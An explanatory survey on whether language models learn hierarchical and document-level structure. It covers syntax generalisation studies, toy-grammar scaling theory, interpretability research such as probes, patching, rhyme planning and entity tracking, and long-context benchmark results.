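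The limits matter more for documents that record a long series of dependent changes, such as a file of hundreds of amendments that keep renumbering each other's clauses, or a program whose variables depend on thousands of earlier updates. A model with a fixed number of layers will probably fail on these in a single pass once they exceed some length, and wider vectors will hardly help. The model then has to write out intermediate steps or use a program that tracks the changes.

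A model's failures on ordinary nesting need some other explanation. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes tests on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" must agree with "man". Variants of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two early transformers, were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" and worse than chance with them, although those words don't embed the clause any more deeply. In a later study, a 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as people after being given two example sentences.

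## Whether predicting the next token teaches hierarchy

Even if a transformer can follow nested clauses with some setting of its parameters, training may instead produce a shortcut that predicts the training text equally well. This could happen with supply contracts that nobody has amended. Linguists have studied the same problem in single sentences, where it is much easier to control what a model has seen.

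### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Suppose a model has to put "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into the present tense. A hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject of the sentence, and a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun before it. Both rules give "smiles" here, because both nouns are singular. But if "peacock" becomes "peacocks", the linear rule gives "smile", and only the hierarchical rule still gives the correct "smiles".

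In a second task, models turn statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

McCoy, Frank and Linzen turned these tasks into a standard test. All the training examples fit both rules, but the final test contains only sentences for which the rules give different answers. A model that has learned the linear rule scores 100 per cent on the kinds of sentence it was trained on and zero on the final test. Their 2020 study compared recurrent networks. According to *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), it found that only networks with a tree built into their design consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Later studies found that transformers also learned the linear rule.

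*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that those transformer studies had stopped training too early. Accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off long before the models learned the hierarchical rule. When it levelled off, accuracy on the final test averaged less than 50 per cent. With training extended to 300,000 steps, the average rose to about 80 per cent, and several runs were nearly perfect. Among models with 2 to 10 layers, those in the middle did best, while the shallowest and deepest rarely succeeded, so adding layers doesn't always help, at least on a small dataset.

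The delay seems to come from the data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained each version of their models from 50 random starting points. The question examples were the same each time and always fitted both rules, but the training data could also include statements that the model only had to repeat. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle of another, as "who doesn't sing" is in the unicorn sentence, all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When every statement had one, the models strongly favoured that rule.

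Qin and colleagues explain this by the distance between subject and verb. If extra clauses come only at the end of a statement, the verb stays close to its subject, and counts of neighbouring words predict the verb well. A clause between the subject and the verb can be any length, so it's more efficient to keep track of the subject.

The variety of sentence shapes among the repeated statements also mattered. With fewer than five shapes, models memorised them and couldn't extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, accuracy on the final test swung up and down during training. With 50 or more, models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. All of them scored 100 per cent on familiar sentences, so a benchmark that resembles the training data couldn't have shown these differences.

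This partly supports both sides. Predicting tokens can teach a hierarchical rule without anyone building a tree into the network. Qin and colleagues cite *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* as finding that transformers learn such a rule only with a language-modelling objective. But the training data must contain the right evidence in enough variety. That evidence can come from a different task, so a model might learn from statutes how replacement works even if every contract in its training data was ambiguous.

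Large models' training data apparently contains enough evidence of this kind about sentences. Lappin gives a sentence in which "the students" is the subject of "submit", although "program", "Department" and "colleague" are all closer to the verb. Such sentences get harder for people as more nouns intervene, and they did for recurrent networks too. Lampinen pointed out that people tested on nested sentences had received instructions, while the early transformers that failed on them had not. After two example sentences, which contain less information than those instructions, a 70-billion-parameter model beat people on almost every nested structure. Oh and Linzen attribute results like this to memory, since a model has access to every earlier word and people don't. Models that outscore people therefore may not process the sentences as people do.

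### Grammars that no model could memorise

Sentences like these have only a few levels, and nobody can be sure which ones a large model saw in training. Artificial grammars avoid both problems.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented grammars with seven levels. In the hardest ones, each level has three symbols, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols from the level below. The result is a string of hundreds of 1s, 2s and 3s. They estimate that a person who had the grammar's tree would need scratch paper and perhaps half an hour to check one string. Models the size of the small GPT-2 learned the grammars from the strings alone. Given the first 50 tokens of a new string, they usually completed it without breaking a rule. The hardest grammar probably allows more than $10^{80}$ strings, so the models can't have memorised them.

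Allen-Zhu and Li tested what the models had stored by training probes, small models that read a given property from a network's internal activity. These probes predicted the hidden symbols above each token. On the hardest grammar, they were right 94 per cent of the time for a middle level and 86 per cent for the level just below the root, compared with 45 and 69 per cent for probes on an untrained network. Newer ways of encoding position raised accuracy for the level just below the root from 86 to about 94 per cent.

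The models stored information about each phrase around its last token, and attention was stronger between the ends of neighbouring phrases. This resembles dynamic programming, the textbook method for such grammars, which works out what kinds of phrase short stretches of text could form and then combines them into longer phrases.

The training task made a difference. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in missing tokens using the text on both sides, did worse near the root, at 78 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the nearest 20 or so tokens are usually enough to fill in a gap, so the model rarely needs the deeper levels. Predicting the next token seems to depend more on those levels.

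Learning a grammar doesn't prevent memorisation, though. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained 18 open models on strings from artificial languages, going over the same strings many times. They count a string as memorised once the model predicts it better than it could have by learning the language from all the other strings. If the lowest loss without the string is 0.8 and the loss with it is 0.6, the memorisation score is

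$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{0.8} = 0.25.$$

A low loss on a string is weak evidence that a model memorised it, since a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorised that list. Even by a stricter measure than low loss, models had memorised some strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones. So a model that recites passages from its training data may still have learned the rules behind them. Pretraining usually repeats text much less than these experiments did, so the amount of memorisation may differ.

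### What each deeper level costs

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) worked out how much text a model needs to learn another level of hierarchy in a simple family of grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each level has $v$ symbols. Each symbol can be written in $m$ ways, each a string of $s$ symbols from the level below. After $L$ levels, the text has $s^L$ tokens. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can be written as the same string.

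A model never sees the hidden symbols, but it can infer them. Two strings that express the same symbol have the same statistical relation to the text around them, so the model can group them together, treat the groups as symbols and repeat the process one level up. It can do this only if the relation stands out from chance. Each extra level makes the correlation between tokens $m$ times weaker. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each level needs $m^2$ times as many examples as the last:

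$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-m/v^{s-1}}.$$

With $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$, each level costs 64 times as much as the one below:

| Level | Tokens covered | Examples needed | Different strings to memorise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 4 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 16 | 89 million | $10^{15}$ |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7 billion | $3 \times 10^{29}$ |

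For very short stretches, memorising is about as easy as learning the rule, which fits the finding that models behave like n-gram models early in training. From level 3 on, memorising quickly becomes infeasible.

Small transformers trained on three-level grammars improved in steps, at roughly the amounts of data the theory predicted. The theory doesn't prove that training must work this way, and it assumes that every tree has the same shape.

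*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) drops that last assumption. Each symbol can expand into two or three others, so the model also has to infer where phrases begin. With eight possible tokens, guessing the last one blindly gives a loss of 3 bits. Using the two tokens before it reduces the loss to about 1.75 bits, but the model still can't determine whether the last phrase contains three tokens or two. Once it identifies the phrase before it, the loss falls to about 1 bit, and learning the deeper levels lowers it further.

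Transformers went through these stages in order. Parley examined them at roughly 1,000, 16,000, 262,000 and 2.1 million training steps, and probes found the hidden symbols that each stage required. The test sentences all had a shape found in only one in 8,192 training sentences. Parley calls this shape "practically unseen", which is a slight exaggeration, because at 128 new sentences per step, training would have included about 33,000 such sentences by the last checkpoint. But there are about $4 \times 10^{16}$ possible sentences of that shape, so memorisation can't explain the result.

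Networks need far fewer examples to learn deep structure when the examples are labelled. According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), a deep network that learns to name the top symbol of each text needs about $n_c m^L$ labelled examples, where $n_c$ is the number of possible labels. For 32 labels and three levels ($L=3$) with $m=8$, that is about 16,000 examples, compared with 1.4 million for predicting the last token. The tasks differ, but the gap favours the weaker claim about scale, which includes training on problems with checkable answers.

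### From toy grammars to real documents

Nobody knows the value of $m$ for English, but researchers can measure how quickly correlations between words fade with distance. If they fade as $n^{-\beta}$ at a distance of $n$ tokens, the same argument about noise says that a model trained on $P$ tokens can use context up to a distance of about

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured $\beta$ as 0.88 in simple AI-written children's stories and 0.94 in Wikipedia articles. Doubling the usable distance therefore takes about 3.4 to 3.7 times as much text, far less than the 64 times in the toy grammar. The theory also correctly predicted how fast the loss of small models would fall with more data, without fitting any parameters to those losses.

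However, the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Extending the same formula from 30 tokens to 100,000 gives an estimate of about four million times as much Wikipedia text, but this is unreliable because the Wikipedia correlations follow a different curve beyond about 32 tokens. The estimate also assumes that a model has to learn each distance from the correlations at that distance.

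The toy grammar has new random rules at every level, but real documents let a model reuse what it has learned. "Replace clause X with Y" means the same thing whether the two clauses are ten words or a hundred pages apart, so a model could learn the rule from short examples and then only have to apply it over a longer distance. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position, can learn toy grammars from less data than their theory predicts. Models can also pick up some hierarchy from the context window. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fairly small models could learn, without further training, to predict random tokens arranged in repeating chunks of chunks.

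Correlations between words are only a rough guide to how a text's meaning is organised. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, approached meaning more directly. They had language models split 925 stories from Reddit into at most $K$ coherent pieces, then split those pieces, and so on down to single words or pieces that the model wouldn't split. The trees had at least seven levels. Zhong and colleagues compared the sizes of the pieces with those from random splitting, in which all

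$$\binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$$

ways to divide $n$ tokens are equally likely and some pieces may be empty. For 20 tokens and $K=4$, there are 1,771 ways. The best fit was $K=4$ for the Reddit stories, 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry.

Zhong and colleagues also found that a random tree with $K=4$ contains about 2.5 nats of information per token, while a language model's average surprisal on the Reddit stories was 2.56. They take this as evidence that the organisation of meaning accounts for much of the unpredictability of text. The match is striking, but the trees describe only uncertainty about where a piece of text ends, which is different from uncertainty about which word comes next.

 

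The result also depends on whether the positions of empty pieces count, though these positions have no clear meaning in a text. *Information Theory of Random Composition Trees* (Sivan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that ignores them. In that version, the information per token peaks at $K=4$ and then declines, so poetry would no longer be less predictable than fiction.

Their mathematics is more useful for showing where in the tree the information lies. A split of a large piece holds more information than a split of a small one, but the amount grows slowly. With $K=4$, it is 2.3 nats for a piece of 2 tokens, 12.1 for 100 tokens and 18.9 for 1,000. Splits of small pieces hold most of the total because there are so many more of them. In a version of the model with an exact formula, also with $K=4$, splits of pieces of 100 tokens or more hold about 4 per cent of the tree's information,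 and those of 1,000 tokens or more hold about 0.6 per cent. If real texts are at all similar, next-token training gets very little signal from the top of the tree.

Examples of whole-document structure are also scarce. Even if all the training text came in documents of 100,000 tokens, nine trillion tokens would make only 90 million of them. If learning from these documents took as many examples as the toy grammar did, that would be just about enough for level 4. The pump contract doesn't require so many long examples, because definitions, exceptions and replacements also occur in short texts. Next-token prediction is more likely to fall short on relations that don't, such as how a remark in chapter 2 of a novel prepares for its ending, or why a large program is divided up the way it is.

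## What has been found inside trained models

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer is unreliable. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Their 2025 study, in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, found that the network had used a different method. One pathway estimated the sum at about 92. Another looked up the last digit, which is 5 whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and combining the two results gave 95.

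The same lookup was active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. When the researchers swapped in the lookup for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Chang and colleagues had named this kind of reuse as one way to overcome the limits of simple pattern matching.

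For document structure, too, we want to know two separate things, whether the network has a record of a relation and whether that record affects the answer.

### Reading a property from the network

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many texts and save the vectors from one layer. They label each vector with a property, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence, and train a small model, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain information about the property.

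The best-known early example is the "structural probe" that Hewitt and Manning published in 2019. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, so the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix $B$ that would turn differences between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ into distances in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

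"A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations" (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) examined BERT, an early transformer whose training data contained no syntax trees. The paper describes a linear transformation of BERT's word vectors that places words close together when few links separate them in the sentence's syntax tree. Connecting the words that the transformation placed closest together recovered about 80 per cent of the links in annotated trees, compared with about 60 per cent for a baseline with untrained layers.

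The baseline's 60 per cent is a warning, because a probe can do a lot of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in the same year, the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "pump" might always be a 3 and "clause" always a 7, and trained the same probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe memorising words. They subtract this score from the real one:

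$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

Suppose one probe gets 97 per cent on the real labels and 93 on the random ones, while a simpler probe gets 95 and 70. The simpler probe is better evidence about the network, even though it scores lower on the real labels.

A selective probe can still detect something that only correlates with the property. Exceptions usually belong to the nearest clause, so a probe for the scope of an exception could score well using only the exception's position. The network may also not use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

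### Changing what is inside

The evidence is stronger if changing the representation changes the answer. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts that differ in one respect, copy a vector from one run into the other and see how the output changes. For example, versions A and B of the contract test differ only in which clause the exception belongs to, and the Supplier escapes liability only in A. If copying the vectors at the exception from A into B made the model answer that the Supplier is not liable, those vectors would contain a record of the exception's scope, and the model would be using it.

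Interventions can also mislead. Removing almost any part of a network does some damage, so careful researchers also remove random parts of the same size for comparison. Researchers often have to set a representation well outside its normal range to get an effect. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Anthropic's team had to use six times the usual activation. The response to such a large change may not reflect how the model normally works.

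### A rhyme chosen in advance

In Anthropic's study, researchers also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" (directions in the network's activity that respond to that word) were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers had guessed that the model would write word by word without much forethought.

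The team then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. The model had originally continued one poem about rain with "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all". With "green" injected, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", so the planned word shaped the rest of the line too.

Three 2026 studies of open models reached different conclusions about how common implicit planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's activations for lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and lines with another, such as "pain", and added it to the activations at the end of a first line. In most models, the second line then took the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymes with the first line. Maar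 and colleagues call implicit planning universal.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, chose more carefully where to alter the model's internal vectors. If researchers alter the vector at the rhyming word itself, the model can look back at that word when it needs a rhyme, so a changed rhyme doesn't show that the model planned it. Altering the vector at the line break is a better test. Probes could read the coming rhyme there in the largest model of each of three families. But patching that vector had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, so those models hardly used the information it contained. Only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although these tests used just five pairs of prompts.

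Hanna and Ameisen also require the planned word to shape the words before it. In their simplest case, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

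The same model did less well on couplets. Steering changed the rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the new lead-in suited the new rhyme no better than the original lead-in did. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only where it lowers the loss enough, and only after they have exhausted simpler methods. If so, models should learn to plan whole documents late, because document structure affects so few tokens. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, since the model then has to continue from its own earlier words.

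### Heads that learn what to copy

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute their own attention weights. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If a contract has already mentioned "Delivery Loss", such a head makes the model more likely to predict "Loss" the next time "Delivery" appears. But if the contract also defines a "Delivery Date", an ordinary induction head divides its attention between "Loss" and "Date".

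Saanum and colleagues traced small models' skill at predicting nested random sequences to attention heads that can distinguish between different orderings of the same tokens. In their simpler task, a sequence contained four arrangements of the same eight random tokens. Each arrangement appeared eight times, in shuffled order, for 256 tokens in all. For example, with three tokens, *c* is followed by *a* in the arrangement *bca* but by *b* in *cba*, so the model has to work out which arrangement it is in to predict the token after *c*.

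The harder task added another level, in which four arrangements of four tokens made up a larger block. The four kinds of block differed in the order of their arrangements. When one arrangement ended, the model could predict the next token only by identifying which kind of block it was in.

The main tests used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Induction heads in the earlier layers kept attending to successors from every arrangement. Some induction heads in the later layers, the adaptive heads, increasingly attended to successors from the correct arrangement. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, the two smaller models' performance fell to chance and the largest model's got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. Four models from other families and generations also had adaptive heads.

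The adaptive heads depend on other heads that carry information forward from preceding tokens. A probe on some of these other heads could determine with over 90 per cent accuracy whether the current arrangement was the same as the previous one. When the researchers switched off just one of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the text, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right arrangement.

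This is certainly pattern matching, because the model finds an earlier place that resembles the current one and copies what came next. In the simpler task the resemblance needn't be deep. Matching a slightly longer run of tokens is usually enough, because about 95 per cent of the time, three consecutive tokens from one arrangement don't appear together in any of the other three.

In the harder task, the model has to recognise arrangements before it can recognise blocks made of them. Probes detected blocks in later layers than arrangements, and detected blocks more clearly in larger models. The tokens were random, so the model could not have got the answer from recall or from word statistics learned in training. The same mechanism can therefore match patterns and track a hierarchy.

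A small test with ordinary sentences gave a similar result. After a text about the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, an adaptive head at "San" attended more to "Antonio" when the writer had just mentioned the Alamo again. But this method needs an earlier example to copy, and the pump contract has none because it replaces clause 14 only once. Saanum and colleagues say it is unclear whether their circuit could learn abstract relations from a few examples.

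### Keeping track of things that change

A model that reads an amendment has to use the new text in place of the old. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of this task. The model reads a list of what is in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". It then has to name the contents of one box.

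CodeLlama-13B, the main model Tang and colleagues tested, seems to gather the relevant facts all at once after it reaches the question. They found no sign that it updates a table of all the boxes as it reads. At the last token of the question, probes could tell whether an object was in the box being asked about nearly 90 per cent of the time, but they correctly identified the box each mentioned object was in less than 30 per cent of the time.

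For objects that someone puts in a box, this works well. Some heads find the earlier mention of the box and pass on its place in the list, and later heads use that place to fetch the object. Removal is cruder. The model marks the object as removed, whichever box it came from. The standard test can't reveal this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three new kinds of problem where it should fail, and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out:

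| Problem | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The hat problem is slightly unfair, since a person might assume that the writer meant Box 3. The pill problems are a cleaner test. When the researchers erased the removal mark in the pill problems that the models had failed, both models included the missing pill in their answers about three-quarters of the time. Impressively, the researchers used their study of the mechanism to predict errors that the standard test had missed.

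The same error could occur with a contract. If the main agreement and a schedule both have a clause 14, and an amendment deletes the one in the schedule, a model that uses this shortcut might ignore both. The larger model made fewer of these errors on all three problems, which gives some support to the view that scale helps. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that accuracy on more natural stories also rises with scale and eventually exceeds human accuracy, but this result doesn't show how the models reach their answers.

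### Good predictions from a bad map

The strongest contrary evidence comes from models that predict well without a coherent representation of what they are predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, so an ordinary test of next-token accuracy would suggest that they had learned the city's street layout.

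Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the predictions fitted any single map. Two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same turns from there, while routes that lead to different junctions should differ in at least one possible continuation. The models often failed these checks, and a map reconstructed from their output contained streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets. Forcing occasional detours cut one model's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. Models trained on random wandering formed better maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they had seen more varied turns. Qin and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in sentences.

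The orbit study that Krishnan cites is a 2025 follow-up by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* When they fine-tuned their orbit model to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between groups of solar systems.

Earlier researchers had found a record of the board inside models trained on the game Othello, and had changed the models' predicted moves by editing it. Vafa and colleagues also tested such models. When they fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it sometimes got squares wrong, but the wrong board could allow exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had learned only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. This seems the most useful of their results for document structure, because training on unamended contracts would leave the same kind of gap.

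*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared two kinds of small network that draw the same picture. One kind came from a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. In one such network, which drew a skull, changing a single parameter could open the mouth or close an eye. The other kind learned to copy the finished picture by ordinary training. Its output was almost identical, but changing its parameters distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to parts such as the mouth or eyes.

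Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation and suspect that large models have it too. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture, so extending it to language models is a big step. Other findings are mixed. A single lookup used for both sums and citations counts against their suspicion, while a removal mark that doesn't record which box it applies to is the sort of defect they have in mind.

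### From sentences to documents

There is far less evidence about whole documents than about sentences. Most of the experiments use a few sentences or a few hundred tokens. Nobody seems to have found a model's internal representation of a definition's scope in a hundred-page document, changed that representation, and shown that the model's answer changed to match.

*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) provides the best causal evidence about relations between passages. Miao and Kan fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to complete "Bob is hungry, so" or "Bob is hungry, but" with either "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed". It got about 80 per cent of such problems right. Copying the activations of about 200 connections from the "so" run into the "but" run restored about 90 per cent of the preference the model had shown in the "so" run, whereas copying 200 random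 connections had almost no effect. The connections they found using one linguistic theory of discourse also worked for examples annotated under others. However, the words "so" and "but" indicate the relation in these examples, and no such word links the failed pump to the seal stored in sunlight.

The results for plot are less encouraging. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of short stories that differ only in whether a later event contradicts an earlier passage. Probes told the two versions apart about 80 per cent of the time at the end of the contradictory sentence, but were close to chance by the end of the story in the smaller models. The information may have stayed at the contradictory sentence, where attention could still reach it, as with the boxes.

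If so, the models made poor use of it. Asked to rate coherence out of 7, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories 6.63 on average and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B did better, with 6.47 and 4.61. The models were also more sensitive to events that clashed with the setting than to those that clashed with a character's established habits, whereas human readers show no such difference. General knowledge covers what people wear to a formal restaurant, but a reader can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story. The result suggests that the models relied on general knowledge when they should have relied on the text, like a reader who answers from what clause 14 usually says.

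In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did intervene, but they studied how story-like a passage is, which is simpler than plot. They looked for features that are more active when a passage is more like a story. Switching off such features in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss most on the most story-like passages (a correlation of 0.84, against 0.04 for random features). The passages had a median length of 104 words, and some of the features that tracked story-likeness most closely seem to respond mainly to punctuation.

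The only evidence for plans longer than a line of verse comes from decoding. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph. The reconstructions were about as good as those from a model that had seen the paragraph's first five tokens. They also tried to decode an outline of the entire answer before the model began writing. The outlines usually got the general subject roughly right but few details, and the subject may have been clear from the prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, there was little sign of the next paragraph's topic before the paragraph break.

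*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes probes for a token's position in the document, which segment it is in, and its position within that segment, but the documents are only 512 tokens long. In *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, Xiang (2026) trained small transformers that received each token's paragraph number as a separate input, then changed the numbers without changing the text. On Wikipedia text, the loss was 5.41 nats with the true numbers, 5.56 with random ones and 5.76 with the same number everywhere. The models used the paragraph structure, but the input supplied it, so they didn't have to find it themselves.

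For software, the evidence is mostly about behaviour. *RepoReasoner* (2026), for example, finds that models rarely identify the full chain of files that a test calls, but doesn't look inside the models to see why.

The gap exists partly because this research takes so much work. Hanna and Ameisen note that open studies of circuits in models with more than 8 billion parameters are still rare, and a long document adds many more positions where a relation might be stored. Kelly raises a deeper problem, which is that researchers explain one circuit at a time. He compares a complete catalogue of circuits to a parts list for an engine, which doesn't explain how the engine works. A model might have a sound mechanism for definitions and another for exceptions, and still fail on a contract where one changes the effect of the other.

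## How well models understand long documents they read

If the sceptics are right about tangled documents, a model should do worse as the links inside a document multiply, even when the document fits easily in its context window. Most published tests can't measure this directly because they make the text longer without making it more tangled. A hundred extra pages of pump specifications in the supply contract wouldn't change the legal question, but six more amendments would add only a page or two, and each could reverse the answer.

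A model can therefore score low because of the amount of text or because of the relations within it. Except where noted, the models in the tests below read the text without search tools or code.

### Finding a passage

In the best-known long-document test, the model must answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text. This is now too easy for good models, so OpenAI reports a harder version, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a very long chat in which a user has asked for many poems, essays and other short pieces. In the eight-needle version, the user has made the same request eight times, and the model must reproduce one of the replies, such as the sixth poem about penguins. Searching for "penguins" finds all eight poems, so the model must also track their order.

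OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on chats of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on chats of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. These are each model's best results across all reasoning settings, so everyday results may be lower.

Slightly older models were much worse at long range. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight kinds of task, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. On eight-needle MRCR, GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 per cent over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but only 47.3 per cent over the whole range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85.0 to 49.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues accepted only exact answers and averaged over lengths, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

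*Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, found that models used information less well when it was in the middle of a long input than near either end. The best models no longer seem to have this problem in retrieval. MRCR spreads its needles throughout the chat, so a model that often missed those in the middle couldn't score 96 per cent.

But in MRCR the model only has to copy what it finds. With the pump contract, that would mean reciting the contract's First Amendment, which is easier than working out how it affects clause 9. A high score mainly rules out one explanation for failure, that the amendment was too far away for the model to find.

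### Following links

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context window with a list of one-way links between nodes whose names are strings of digits and letters. In the "parents" task, the model names every node that links directly to a given one. In the "breadth-first search" task, it names every node a certain number of steps from a starting node. For a contract, the first task would be like listing the clauses that cite clause 14, and the second like listing the clauses reached by following exactly three cross-references from clause 9. Since the node names mean nothing, a model can't guess the answer from similar documents.

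The score, F1, penalises both missing and invented nodes. If $P$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct and $R$ is the share of correct nodes that it found, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives these scores, as percentages:

| Model | Parents, 256K tokens | Parents, 1M | Search, 256K | Search, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
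| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

GPT-5.5 scored about 30 points lower on both tasks with the longer text. Mythos 5 scored less than 3 points lower on the parents task but nearly 12 points lower on the search. So the stronger model found links in a very long text almost as well as in a shorter one, but did worse when it had to follow them in sequence. This makes sense, because if the model misses a node at the first step, it may also miss everything beyond that node.

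The comparison between companies is less reliable. GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic reworded the search question to remove an ambiguity and corrected the scoring of questions whose right answer is an empty list.

GraphWalks tests the sceptics' prediction more directly than most benchmarks, because its text consists almost entirely of links and a longer text has more of them. The results partly support the sceptics, since accuracy falls as the number of links grows. But accuracy has also risen from one model to the next, by 11 points between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on the longer search. The test is easy in one respect, because every link is explicit and of the same type, and no link cancels another the way the amendment cancels the old clause 14.

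Scores for the newest models seem to be missing. Anthropic tested long context only with a programming task in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, and did the same for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists only MRCR under long context.

### Reading every part

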